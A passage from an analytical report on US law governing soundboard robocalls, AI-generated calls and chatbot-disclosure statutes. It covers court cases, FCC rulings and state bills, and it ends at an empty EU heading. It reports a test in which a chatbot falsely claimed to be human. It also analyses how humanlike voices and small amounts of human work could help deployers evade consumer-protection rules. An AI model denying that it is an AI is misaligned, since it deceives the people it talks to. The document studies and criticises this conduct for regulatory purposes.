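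The Soundboard Association sued to restore the 2009 letter and lost twice. In April 2017 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the staff had merely interpreted an existing rule and so had not needed to consult the public first. It also rejected a free-speech argument based on the rule's more lenient treatment of charities. A year later the appeals court threw out that decision and dismissed the case, because a staff letter is not a final agency decision and nobody can challenge it in court. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019, which left the staff's reading in place without an appeals court ruling on whether it was correct.

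Wilkins had little sympathy for companies that said they had relied on the earlier letter. He wrote that Greisman had never approved of handling several customers at once, so no company could reasonably have relied on her letter to justify it. The association's members had also not told the FTC about the practice, which the agency discovered on its own.

In its petition to the Supreme Court, the industry described a choice between closing down and risking penalties of up to about $40,000 a call. PACE (2019), a telemarketing trade association, told the justices that businesses would have to "stop using Soundboard and lay off employees" or risk penalties. Its spokesperson had taken a different position in 2013, when she told *TIME* that nobody in the association had done anything like Samantha West and that it sounded to her like a robocall.

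### Amy from the Security Help Center

The FTC staff's letters concerned only the TSR, so people who received soundboard calls could still sue under the TCPA. One recipient, Robert Braver of Oklahoma, sued NorthStar Alarm Services, which sells home security systems, and Yodel Technologies, which NorthStar had hired to find customers between February and October 2016. The 2009 letter was still in force throughout that period.

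The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma, in *Braver v. NorthStar Alarm Services* (2019), described how the campaign worked. A computer dialed the numbers, detected when a likely customer answered, and passed the call to a Yodel operator in India. The operator pressed a button, and the customer heard "Hello this is Amy, I am security advisor, can you hear me okay?" Other calls used the names Joe or Billy. The operators followed a script that told them which buttons to press and in what order, so they had little control over the conversation.

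The recording of Braver's own call shows this. He asked what company was calling, and the voice asked whether he was a U.S. citizen. He said yes and asked again, and the voice asked whether his home had at least two bedrooms. Later he explained at some length that he didn't understand why his neighborhood was supposed to have a problem with false alarms. The voice said "That's fine" and asked whether he had a security system.

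NorthStar and Yodel admitted that they had no consent, but argued that the TCPA's wording did not cover soundboards. The law restricts calls that use a recorded voice "to deliver a message", and they said a soundboard delivers many short messages rather than one. The judge replied that delivering several messages still counts as delivering a message, just as someone asked whether there was a thunderstorm yesterday would say yes even if there were two.

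The companies also argued that Congress was worried about machines that cannot respond to people, and that soundboard calls involve a human. The judge found no exception for human involvement in the statute. He added that Braver's call was a good example of what worried Congress.

The judge called Amy's pitch plainly deceptive in some respects, and predatory if a vulnerable person heard it. But he found the deception "ultimately immaterial" to the legal issues, because the calls would have been just as unlawful if Amy had been introduced as a recording. Under this reading of the TCPA, fooling people neither reduces nor increases a company's liability.

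The record does show that the companies hid who was paying for the calls. Amy said she was with the "Security Help Center", a name that Yodel made up and NorthStar's salespeople also used when they followed up. After a complainant worked out that NorthStar was involved, someone at NorthStar emailed Yodel, "I am feeling exposed, please advise." The judge accepted that the writer was worried about bad publicity, not the use of recordings. Even so, people who do not know which company is behind a call will find it hard to sue.

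The invented name did not protect NorthStar, because the case rested on Yodel's own files. Braver's expert started with 78 million call records and discarded every call on which a recording might not have played, which left 252,765 calls to 239,630 people. At the TCPA's basic award of $500 per call, the total would be about $126 million. NorthStar renegotiated Yodel's fee in September 2016 to try to make the campaign "financially viable", and dropped Yodel about a month later.

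NorthStar had also tried to leave the legal risk with Yodel, which had assured it that the calls complied with the TCPA. The judge held NorthStar responsible anyway, because it had reviewed the script, supplied the zip codes, set the rate at which Yodel transferred customers, and told Yodel which numbers to stop calling. So a deployer that directs a vendor's campaign cannot count on an attribution effect merely because the vendor made the calls. Another court ruled against a cruise line over soundboard calls later in 2019, according to JD Supra (2019).

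The two companies meanwhile asked the FCC for the exemption that the FTC had taken away. NorthStar applied in January 2019, and Saunders (2019), of the National Consumer Law Center, filed comments on its petition on behalf of several consumer groups. Yodel applied in September, two months after losing to Braver. It argued that its calls were not prerecorded messages because a human operator selected each clip in real time (National Law Review), which was close to the argument that had persuaded Greisman ten years earlier. If the FCC disagreed, Yodel wanted a waiver for all its soundboard calls before May 12, 2017, the day the FTC staff's reversal took effect (Mintz (2019)). It said it had relied in good faith on both agencies' earlier statements, according to Manatt's *Sounding Out Stakeholders on Soundboard Technology*.

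The FCC denied both petitions in late December 2020. It ruled that "soundboard callers use a prerecorded voice to deliver a message" (JD Supra) and that they need consent even if a live agent controls the recording. From then on, having a person operate the soundboard made no difference under either of the main federal laws on sales calls.

### A click for every call

A human did make a difference under the TCPA's restrictions on dialing equipment. The statute defines an autodialer as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. A company that uses one to call cellphones without consent owes the same $500 per call.

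Lawyers and judges argued for years over whether the legal definition of an autodialer covered a computer that works through a stored list of customers or debtors. Companies that used such lists had another defense, the human-intervention test, which came from earlier FCC statements. Under this test, equipment that cannot dial without a person is not an autodialer.

One way to keep a calling system from being classed as an autodialer is to have a person launch each call. In 2018 a federal court in New Jersey held that a "human call initiator" system of this kind was not an autodialer because it could not place a call without manual human intervention (National Law Review). An FCC bureau took a similar view. It required a person to dial "actively and affirmatively", one number at a time, and added that using such a system was not an "evasion" of the TCPA (Kelley Drye).

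Whether the bureau was right about evasion depends on what the click accomplishes. A person can launch only so many calls in an hour, so if Congress was worried about machines dialing thousands of numbers a minute, it wanted a slower system like this one. But if the same people get the same unwanted calls, the click changes little besides the company's legal position.

Gail Wofford's case supports the less charitable view. She received hundreds of calls from Portfolio Recovery Associates, a debt collector, and sued it without a lawyer. The company had placed the calls on systems from the vendor LiveVox, including one named PRA Manual Click. In *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the debt collector. A LiveVox executive had sworn that the system could not dial automatically or generate random or sequential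 numbers, did not store numbers, and required a person to launch every call.

Wofford pointed out that LiveVox sold other systems that could dial automatically, and compared the basic platform to a car that can do 120 miles an hour. The judge accepted the comparison but wrote that LiveVox had in effect fitted a governor to the debt collector's car so that it could do only 60. LiveVox had designed the collector's version to have different features from its other systems, and ran it on separate servers.

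This design fits the statute closely. Liability under the TCPA's autodialer provision depends on what the equipment can do, so a company can lose a case over a feature it never used. The safest product therefore lacks the feature. For recorded voices, liability depends only on what the company actually played on the call. Wofford lost on that point too. She said she remembered recorded messages, but a child had erased her answering machine, so she had no evidence to counter the executive's sworn statement that the system could not play them.

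*Nice Win!* (2026), a post on the legal blog TCPAWorld, welcomed the result but cautioned against reading much into it. Wofford's arguments were undeveloped, and no expert had examined the LiveVox system on her behalf. The finding that the system could not dial by itself is therefore based on the account of the company that built it.

By then the click had lost much of its legal value. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment is an autodialer only if it uses a random or sequential number generator to store or produce phone numbers. Most businesses call from a list, so their dialers now usually fall outside the definition whether or not anyone clicks.

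In August 2026 a federal court in Missouri dismissed a suit by a woman who said a basement-repair company had used an autodialer to call and text her dozens of times. The court reasoned that a system that merely stores numbers and dials them is not an autodialer. TCPAWorld's *Not an Autodialer* (2026) reports that few such suits now get past the early stages. Suits under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act are up sharply overall in 2026, but those about autodialers are close to an all-time low.

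Duguid therefore made it possible to check why call centers used the click. If they used it only to satisfy the human-intervention test, they should have been dropping it since 2021. Any that keep it may value it for other reasons, or may not trust the courts to keep reading the definition so narrowly.

### Did the rules create these products?

Soundboards predate the 2008 amendment. Call centers had used them widely for about two decades by the time the National Law Review covered the dispute, and Call Assistant was already using one when it wrote to the FTC. The amendment made plain recordings harder to use legally, while the FTC's letter exempted soundboards. Through this selection pressure, of the kind described earlier, companies already selling soundboards gained a legal advantage they had not designed for.

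It is harder to say how strong the pressure was. Accents gave companies a separate reason to buy, but the trade group's remark about one call per operator suggests that this reason wasn't sufficient, even with cheap overseas labor. The industry's prediction that it would collapse without the exemption suggests the same, although litigants have reason to exaggerate the harm they face. Yodel asked for its waiver to cover calls only up to the day the reversal took effect. It may have stopped making such calls by then, or it may have known that it had no excuse for later ones.

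The rule's influence on design is much clearer with click-to-dial. LiveVox already had systems that dialed automatically, yet it built a customer another system that could not. Buyers don't normally want software that does less. The court's order does not give LiveVox's reason, but the most plausible explanation is the TCPA's "capacity" wording, which also explains the separate servers.

In both cases the law favored human labor, and companies supplied as little of it as they could, sometimes only one mouse click or a third of an operator's attention. Neither product gained its legal advantage by passing as human. The people Portfolio Recovery Associates called could not hear the click, so it could not have made them mistake a machine for a person. Samantha West was designed to pass as human, but the exemption did not require it.

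An AI agent that composes its own sentences has no operator, so Greisman's 2009 reasoning would not help it. But it also plays no recordings, so the literal reading she adopted in 2016 does not obviously cover it.

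## Court and agency records: AI voices on the telephone

In November 2023, the FCC opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls. It was interested in conversational programs that deal with consumers "as though they were live human callers", and suggested that the TCPA already covered them. Twenty-six state attorneys general wrote in to agree, and no commenter opposed that reading. In February 2024, the FCC ruled that AI voices are "artificial".

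### The live-agent argument

The attorneys general asked the FCC to rule out any argument that an AI agent good enough to do a live agent's job should be regulated as lightly. The FCC did so to keep "unscrupulous businesses" from exploiting any doubt about the rules. LexBlog's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Robocalls Unlawful* (2024) traces the refusal to the FCC's 2020 decision on soundboards, under which a call needs consent even when a person chooses every recorded reply. A call in which software chooses the replies can therefore hardly be exempt.

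As written, the FCC's test removes the exemption effect, because it depends only on whether a person is speaking. In the earlier example, 10,000 of 100,000 people had agreed to automated calls. An AI agent may call only those 10,000, no matter how well it talks or what they believe about it.

The FCC accepted that some AI calls neither deceive nor annoy anyone, but said that people who want them can consent. It exempts some robocalls from the consent requirement based on their subject, and the Club for Growth relies on this practice in its petition to exempt political calls. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the group's president, David McIntosh, said the FCC should treat political speech as it already treats calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments. The exemption would apply equally to political calls made with a crude recording and those made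 by a conversational agent.

Under the FCC's test, someone who cannot speak and types words for a synthetic voice to read aloud makes an "artificial" call, even though a human chose every word. Software that only changes a live worker's accent is harder to classify, because a person is speaking. Its classification would matter to the overseas call centers that used soundboards to hide accents.

### The unfinished disclosure rule

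In August 2024 the FCC proposed further rules for AI calls, which the Federal Register (2024) published the next month. The rules would exempt calls by people with speech or hearing disabilities who use the technology to communicate, provided the calls contain no unsolicited advertising. They would also define an "AI-generated call" as, roughly, an outbound call in which software processes natural language and produces the voice or text.

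Companies that make such calls would have new duties. When asking for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, they would have to say that these may include AI-generated calls. Written agreements for sales calls would have to include the same statement. Companies would also have to disclose at the start of each call that they were using AI.

A recording of a human salesperson would fall outside the definition of an AI-generated call. The proposal would therefore burden responsive agents but not plain recordings, though robocall rules are supposed to create the opposite incentive. A company that already had consent for both kinds of call might go back to recordings if the announcement lost it enough sales. The FCC seems to have noticed the imbalance, since it asked whether consumers would benefit from disclosures that applied to AI-generated calls but not to other artificial or prerecorded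 voices.

The proposal would do less about the proof effect. A company that skipped the announcement would break the rule, but a recipient would still have to show that the caller was an AI to prove the violation.

The FCC left several practical questions open. Many large companies already hold consent forms that mention artificial voices but not AI, and the FCC asked whether those forms should remain valid. It also asked whether the disclosure at the start of a call should include a special tone or other signal, and whether people should be able to refuse a company's AI calls while still accepting its other robocalls.

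More than two years later, the FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal, so it still doesn't require callers to disclose that a voice is AI. In October 2025 its three commissioners voted unanimously to propose simplifying or eliminating several TCPA rules, including one on abandoned calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

### Courts may now disagree with the FCC

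The FCC's 2024 ruling lost some of its force on June 20, 2025, when the Supreme Court decided McLaughlin v. McKesson. The Hobbs Act sends direct challenges to FCC orders to the federal appeals courts, and many trial judges had concluded that they therefore had to accept those orders in lawsuits between private parties. The justices held 6–3 that trial judges must interpret the law behind an FCC order for themselves, while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view (SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*).

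In February 2026 a federal court in Georgia dismissed a suit against 1800Flowers over marketing texts to numbers on the do-not-call registry, because it did not consider a text message a "telephone call" under the do-not-call provision of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). Hogan Lovells' *District courts increasingly divided on whether the TCPA allows Do-Not-Call claims* (2026) describes a growing split on the question. A federal court in Maryland rejected the written-consent requirement, according to *TCPA Tracker* (2026). If other courts follow it, a company might need only spoken consent for an AI sales call, and would have less to gain from arguing that the AI's voice is not "artificial".

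No court appears to have decided since McLaughlin whether a conversational AI voice is artificial. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, came closest in Trim v. Reward Zone (2023), when it described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". The FCC quoted this remark in its ruling. But Trim was about written text messages, so the judges did not need the remark to decide the case.

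The FCC's reading that AI voices are "artificial" will probably survive. In Trim, the court relied on a dictionary that defined a voice as sound from the human larynx, and a machine's imitation of that sound is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. Congress also wrote "artificial or prerecorded", and if the law covered only recordings, "artificial" would add almost nothing. A deployer could reply that Congress was worried in 1991 about machines that ignored people, and that an agent that listens is different, but relying on that argument would mean risking liability of $500 a call.

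### A human hello

A company could accept that its AI voice is artificial and still argue that it did not use the voice to *make* the call. Two recent decisions support this argument.

In October 2020 the Republican National Committee sent Jacob Howard of Arizona an unsolicited text message with a video of Ivanka Trump. His phone downloaded the video automatically but would play it only if he tapped it. Howard sued on behalf of everyone who had received such messages. In the Ninth Circuit's *Howard v. Republican National Committee* (2026), the majority agreed that the text was a "call" and that the video contained an artificial or prerecorded voice. Howard still lost, two to one. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act makes it unlawful to "make" or "initiate" a call using such a voice, and the majority read this to bar only using the voice "to begin a call".

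Judge Collins, writing for the majority, gave the example of a live caller who asks whether the person is willing to hear a recorded message or complete an automated survey. That call would be lawful, because Congress wanted to spare people from answering the phone and immediately hearing a machine. He added that a broader reading would produce absurd results. For example, a salesperson who put someone on hold could break the law by playing a song with vocals, but not by playing instrumental music.

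Judge Rawlinson dissented. She wrote that her colleagues had in effect changed "make any call" to "begin any call", which only Congress may do, and that courts should read a consumer-protection law in favor of consumers. In *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents "Choose to Listen" Exemption* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief in the case, accused the majority of inventing an exemption. The decision appears to be the first by a federal appeals court to draw this line so clearly, as the defense lawyers Backman and Taub pointed out in *"You Had Me at Hello"–Not at Playback* (2026).

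A trial court in Illinois had reached a similar result three months earlier, in Moore v. Farmers Group. A live operator called Moore and tried to transfer him, but a recording then announced that the number was on a do-not-call list and should not be transferred. The judge dismissed the claim, holding that making a call means dialing, placing or initiating it. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* also quotes the judge's point that this recording had stopped a sales call, as Congress wanted. These facts were about as favorable to the defendant as they could be.

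Neither case involved AI, but together they suggest a product in which a worker says hello, gives the company's name and hands the call to an AI agent. If a sales conversation takes five minutes and the greeting takes fifteen seconds, the company pays for 5% of the labor that a fully human conversation needs, ignoring the wait between calls. As with click-to-dial, the law would be rewarding a small amount of human work.

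Whether the product would hold up in court is uncertain. The live-caller example was not the case before the Ninth Circuit, and the caller in it asks permission before the machine starts talking. If the worker instead asks nothing and a clone of the worker's voice takes over after the greeting, the call fits the court's wording, since a live voice began it. It fits the court's reasoning much less well, because the listener never chose to hear a machine.

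A call that opens with a human greeting and continues with AI-generated speech could fall outside both the FCC's and the FTC's robocall provisions, although the do-not-call rules would still apply. In 2024 the FCC applied its requirements to AI that "initiates any outbound telephone call using an artificial or prerecorded voice", which does not obviously describe an agent that joins the call later. The FTC's sales-call rule covers a call that "delivers a prerecorded message", and an agent that composes its sentences during the call may not be delivering one.

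This would be a real exemption effect, but it would not depend on the AI passing as human, because the company would keep the exemption even if the worker said "I'm handing you to our AI assistant." A company that expected to sell more by hiding the handover would have a commercial reason to clone the worker's voice, and less legal reason not to.

### What the recipient has to allege

When a company asks a judge to dismiss a suit over a call, the judge assumes that the recipient's factual allegations are true and considers whether they support a reasonable inference that the company broke the law. The recipient has to do more than assert that the voice was artificial. Many judges look for details suggesting that no live person was speaking, such as odd pauses, a flat tone, or answers that ignored the question.

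The plaintiff in Blair v. Assurance IQ met this requirement with little detail about the voice. He described three calls placed at exactly the same time on three days, with identical, nonspecific sales pitches. The judge thought he could have said more about the tone and cadence but found that the timing and content were enough, according to Manatt's *Timing, Content and 'Unnatural' Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*. The judge dismissed his claim for triple damages because he had not alleged facts showing that the company acted willfully or knowingly.

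In June 2026 a federal judge in Kansas let Matthew Mayhew's suit against Home Care Pulse proceed based on nearly identical, generic voicemails, even though the messages cut off mid-sentence (TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026)).

Edward Newman had only one voicemail to describe when he sued Abstrakt Marketing Group, a company that finds sales leads for other businesses. He said the audio was distorted, the voice was monotone, there was no background noise, and the message ended abruptly. The judge gave weight to two other facts, that the message opened with "Hello" instead of his name and that Abstrakt's website promoted "voicemail drops", software that leaves a recorded message when nobody answers.

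The judge in Newman also ruled that a plaintiff doesn't have to describe a robotic voice. A real person can record a message in a natural voice with natural pauses, so a message that sounds human is no less likely to be prerecorded. Newman didn't have to allege that he had received several identical messages or that the caller had failed to respond to him, either (TCPAWorld's *DENIED!: Abstrakt Stuck in TCPA Suit Based on "Voicemail Drops"* (2026)).

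Newman weakens the proof effect for recordings, but less so for agents that converse. A voicemail that sounds human could easily be a recording, since leaving recorded messages is a common sales technique. But a call in which the caller answers every question sensibly is just like one from a human salesperson, so the recipient needs information from outside the conversation to make it plausible that the caller was an AI.

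The facts that have helped plaintiffs so far mostly come from recordings, and a conversational agent would leave few of them behind.

| Fact the plaintiff relied on | Case | Would a conversational agent leave it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical or generic messages | Blair, Mayhew | Rarely, because it can vary its wording |
| No greeting by name | Newman | Not if the company has the name |
| Calls at exactly the same time of day | Blair | Only if the company schedules them that way |
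| The company's own advertising | Newman | Yes, if the company advertises its AI calls |

Advertising is the most promising of these for future plaintiffs. If a vendor boasts that nobody can tell its agents from people, plaintiffs can quote that claim against the vendor's customers.

### A voice that did not convince

A suit against Mortgage One Funding, a Michigan lender, is an early complaint about an AI-style voice. A Pennsylvania consumer alleges that in January 2026 a voice from "the Mortgage One Funding rate team" called and offered to lower the consumer's monthly payment. The voice suggested that it was returning an earlier call, which the consumer denies making. It then transferred the consumer to a live person, who continued the pitch.

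According to Mortgage Professional America's *Artificial voice cold calls spark class action against mortgage lender* (2026), the plaintiff says the voice had awkward pauses and odd inflection, and was unmistakably not human but designed to imitate a live person. The plaintiff wants to represent everyone in the United States who got such a call over four years, and puts the total claims above $5 million, which at $500 a call means more than 10,000 calls. The court had not ruled on the merits when the article appeared.

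The reasoning in Howard gives the lender no obvious defense because the machine spoke before the human did. The lender might have had one if the human had spoken first.

The plaintiff also had good reason to describe the voice closely. The number had been on the do-not-call registry since 2023, but a private do-not-call suit requires more than one call within twelve months, and the article describes only one to this consumer. With a single call, the case depends on showing that the voice was artificial.

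Complaints like this one are a biased sample of AI calls. The plaintiff sued because the voice sounded wrong. If another lender used a voice with no odd pauses, the people it called may never have thought of suing, so court files mostly contain agents that failed to pass as human. A shortage of lawsuits about convincing AI voices is therefore weak evidence that companies aren't using them.

### How much a convincing voice saves

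A company's savings from using a more convincing voice for unlawful calls depend on the size of the campaign, because one plaintiff may be able to win a suit on behalf of everyone the company called.

Suppose each person called has the same small chance, p, of noticing the machine, finding a lawyer and alleging enough to get past a motion to dismiss. If a company makes n unlawful calls to different people and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one viable suit appears is

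1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The table uses invented values of p.

| Chance per person (p) | 100,000 calls | 1 million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% |

In a campaign of a million calls, a voice ten times harder to detect than the worst one in the table gives the company almost no protection, because someone will still notice. In a campaign of 100,000 calls, the same improvement gives the company better than a one-in-three chance of never facing a viable suit, and a further tenfold improvement raises that chance to about 90%. Making ten times as many calls cancels the benefit of a voice that is ten times harder to detect.

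The proof effect is therefore strongest for small campaigns with very good voices, though a large caller could try to get the same protection by spreading its calls among many small companies. The calculation probably overstates every caller's risk, because a viable suit can still fail and a judge may refuse to let one person sue on behalf of the rest. But it also leaves out recipients who correctly guess that the voice is AI without hearing anything odd, perhaps because they have read about the company's AI calls.

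Do-not-call claims also limit the savings. Someone on the registry who gets two sales calls from the same company within a year can sue without showing what kind of voice the company used, though on the less generous terms described earlier. A convincing voice is most valuable to a company that calls each person only once or calls numbers that are not on the registry.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on the listener

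Once a suit survives the motion to dismiss, how the voice sounded matters much less. In discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, the recipient's lawyers can ask for the AI vendor's contract and bills, the agent's instructions and any transcripts it produced. A company that paid for 40,000 minutes of synthetic speech in March will struggle to argue that its salespeople made the calls. In the soundboard case against NorthStar, the plaintiff's expert counted calls from a list in the vendor's own files.

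Discovery helps only people who are able to use it. Gail Wofford had no lawyer, expert or saved messages, and she lost her case because of a sworn statement from the calling system's vendor. A recipient who suspects that a caller is an AI would be wise to save the voicemail and write down what was said.

Telephone companies also have records that can show which customer placed a call, when, and for how long. These records don't ordinarily show whether the voice was synthetic, but patterns in them can suggest it, even when the voice sounds human. If a firm with five salespeople is holding 200 conversations at once, software must be handling most of them.

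These records are most useful when the telephone company knows who its customer is. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (April 2026), Carr complained that some of the providers that put calls onto the network do too little to vet their customers. In July the FCC proposed improvements to a database in which voice providers report their efforts against robocalls (*Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database*, 2026). Better vetting would make it easier to find the company behind an invented name, but would not by itself reveal that "Dave" was software.

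A signal in the call itself could reveal that a voice is AI-generated. In its 2023 inquiry, the FCC asked whether callers should have to include a "digital watermark" for this purpose, and its 2024 ruling left the matter open. It has also sought comment on technology that could alert people to AI-generated calls. If a phone could reliably identify an AI voice, sounding human would no longer protect the deployer, because the recipient would not have to notice the difference. Vendors that wanted to hide would leave the watermark out, so it would work best against companies that rent their agents from vendors that follow the rules. For other calls, the phone would have to recognize synthetic speech without the vendor's help.

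## Statutes that require a bot to say it is a bot

A legislature can require deployers to disclose that their agents are software, so that people don't have to infer it from odd pauses or telephone records. Several American states and the European Union now have such laws. The duty depends on the deployer's intent in some places, on whether a customer asks in others, and on whether an ordinary person might be fooled in others.

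Suppose a furniture chain with more than $500 million in annual revenue puts a sales agent on its website. The chat window shows a photograph of a smiling woman named Anna. A language model writes every reply, and no employee reads them. The model could answer at once, but the software waits several seconds and shows three moving dots, as if someone were typing. Nothing on the page identifies Anna as software. The chain sells to consumers in all the places discussed below.

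### California's intent test

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), or SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. Under this law, an automated account counts as a bot if software, not a person, produces "all or substantially all" of what it posts or does. A company may not use a bot to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A company is not liable if it clearly discloses that it is using a bot.

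Anna fits the definition of a bot, but the other requirements are harder to prove. The photograph and the dots suggest that someone wanted customers to imagine a woman typing. But the purpose must also be to deceive them about the *content* of the communication, and everything Anna writes about sofas may be true. A prosecutor would have a better case if Anna wrote "I have this one at home and my kids love it."

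The chain may also not have intended to mislead anyone. It might have rented whichever agent sold the most furniture in a trial, without asking why. SB 1001 targets deliberate deception, so it does little about humanlike agents that spread through selection pressure.

The law might not cover Anna if a person ran the account part of the time. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure* (2019), by the litigator Richard Schwartz and published by the trial lawyers' association ABTL, describes a customer-service account that an employee takes over after a few exchanges to gather information. That account might not count as a bot, even though software handles much of the work.

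The statute doesn't set a threshold for "substantially all". Suppose a court set it at 90%, and Anna's account sends 20,000 messages a day. To keep the account from counting as a bot, the chain would need employees to write just over 2,000 of them, and it could have them close the largest orders while still typing as Anna. Because the definition covers the account as a whole, customers who dealt only with the software might lose the law's protection too. As with click-to-dial, a small amount of human work would give a company a legal advantage.

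SB 1001's prohibition applies on any public website or app, though lawyers have disagreed about whether it covers only large platforms. Schwartz thought it reached only bots on social media platforms with at least 10 million users, which would exclude Anna and every other bot on a retailer's own site. But the 10 million figure appears in the definition of "online platform", a term the statute uses only to relieve those platforms' service providers, such as web hosts, of any duty. The law firm Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) also treats the figure as part of an exemption for service providers.

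SB 1001 sets no penalty and names no enforcer. The $2,500 penalty per violation that people associate with it comes from California's Unfair Competition Law, which the attorney general can enforce, according to Perkins Coie. Schwartz doubted that courts would let private individuals sue under SB 1001, although a deceived customer might have a claim for fraud.

### The bill that would have replaced it

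In 2025 California Assembly member Lori Wilson proposed dropping the intent test. Her bill, AB 410, would have required a bot to disclose in its first message that it was not human, to answer truthfully if asked, and not to mislead people about its identity. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025) quoted a *WIRED* test that shows why the duty to answer truthfully might matter. Meta had labeled its celebrity chatbots as AI, but when a reporter asked one modeled on the chef Roy Choi whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" A clear label might protect the company under SB 1001 despite the denial, but the denial would have violated AB 410.

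Amendments had already narrowed the bill to bots that operated autonomously and that a person could reasonably mistake for a human, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025). The committee understood this to exempt bots "with some form of human oversight". A company might have argued that the exemption covered Anna if a supervisor skimmed the day's chats every evening.

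The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a disclosure duty for all bots, including harmless ones, would violate the First Amendment. It argued that a chatbot with prewritten answers delivers the speech of the people who wrote them. The committee replied that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, but it accepted that prewritten answers have a stronger claim to protection than sentences a model composes. Lawmakers who worry about a constitutional challenge therefore have a reason to regulate responsive agents but not scripted ones, the reverse of what robocall rules do.

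The Assembly passed AB 410 by 77 votes to 2, and Microsoft supported it in the Senate. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held the bill back on August 29, 2025, according to GovBuddy's *AB 410* (2025). CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) lists nothing after that date, and the two-year session has ended, so SB 1001 still has its intent test.

### Utah's duty to answer

In Utah, a company generally has to disclose that a customer is dealing with AI only if the customer asks. Under the Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the customer must make "a clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or AI. "Are you a bot?" would qualify, but a comment about how fast the bot types probably wouldn't, even if the customer had begun to wonder whether it was human.

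Utah added the requirement for a clear question in 2025, when it narrowed its original law. Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* explains that the earlier version required disclosure whenever a consumer asked or prompted the company. Licensed professionals also had a broader duty to disclose without being asked, which now applies only in high-risk interactions, such as those that involve health data or financial advice. The same round of legislation postponed the law's automatic repeal from May 2025 to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025).

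A law that requires a bot to identify itself only when asked rewards companies for making the bot seem human. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the chain can choose between two equally responsive versions of Anna, each of which would have 10,000 chats with customers in Utah. If 5% of customers ask the slightly mechanical version whether it is a bot, and only 0.5% ask the more convincing one, the chain must disclose to 500 customers with the first version but only 50 with the second. If each disclosure costs an average of $2 in lost profit, the more convincing version saves the chain $900, a small amount, without breaking the law.

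Companies can avoid any risk of enforcement by having the agent say it is a bot at the start of each interaction and throughout it. A chain that expected disclosure to reduce its sales would have little reason to do this, because it would have to tell all 10,000 customers instead of 50.

Utah's definition of generative AI also covers only systems that produce "non-scripted outputs" with "limited or no human oversight". If the chain gave Anna only prewritten replies, it could keep the photograph and the dots and ignore questions about whether Anna was real. A false answer might still break Utah's general rules against deceptive selling.

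The same chapter limits the attribution effect, because a company that violates Utah's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the statement or committed the act.

### Would a reasonable person be misled?

Under the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025), a company must clearly notify consumers if its chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing they are dealing with a human. This duty applies regardless of what the company intends or whether a customer asks. Anna almost certainly meets the test because it has a name, a photograph and a typing delay.

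Prewritten replies would not exempt the chain from Maine's law, because it covers chatbots "or any other computer technology". *Maine’s New AI Transparency Law*, by the compliance advisory company CompliancePoint, reads the law as also covering prerecorded messages and soundboards. On that reading, the business using Samantha West would have had to disclose that the voice was a recording.

The words "may mislead" suggest that Maine doesn't have to find a customer who was fooled. The *Model State Law*, a similarly worded draft by the consumer group Public Citizen, makes this explicit by applying "whether or not any consumer is in fact misled". This helps enforcement because customers who never realize they were fooled don't complain.

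California adopted a similar test in September 2026. AB 1609, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in national revenue. It sets no start date, so its duties presumably begin on January 1, 2027, as is usual for California laws. A covered business may not represent a customer service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled". Customer service includes sales to prospective customers, so the law covers Anna. Even if the chain added a disclosure, the photograph alone might violate the ban on representing a chatbot as human.

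An earlier version of the bill required disclosure only if a reasonable person "would be misled", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609* (2026). A prosecutor can more easily prove a violation under the final wording.

The bill's main purpose was to help customers reach a person. According to the committee's analysis, customer service chatbots had become increasingly common "and everybody hates them". During business hours, if a customer asks for a human, a large company must make a good-faith effort to connect them to one within 15 minutes or to offer an appointment within one business day.

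This gives the company another reason to hide that Anna is software, because a customer who believes Anna is an employee has no reason to ask for a person. Suppose disclosure would lead 500 more customers to ask for a person, and each of those conversations costs the chain $6 in wages. Concealment would save $3,000, plus any sales it preserved. Because concealment would be illegal, its profitability would depend on the chance of a penalty.

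From July 2027, Nebraska will also require disclosure if a reasonable person "would be misled". But the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) exempts systems that a business uses solely for customer service, or strictly to give information about its own products and customer accounts. The exemption probably covers Anna, however human it seems. The chain might lose the exemption if it let Anna chat about anything a customer liked, because Anna would then be doing more than customer service.

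### The European Union's exception for the obvious

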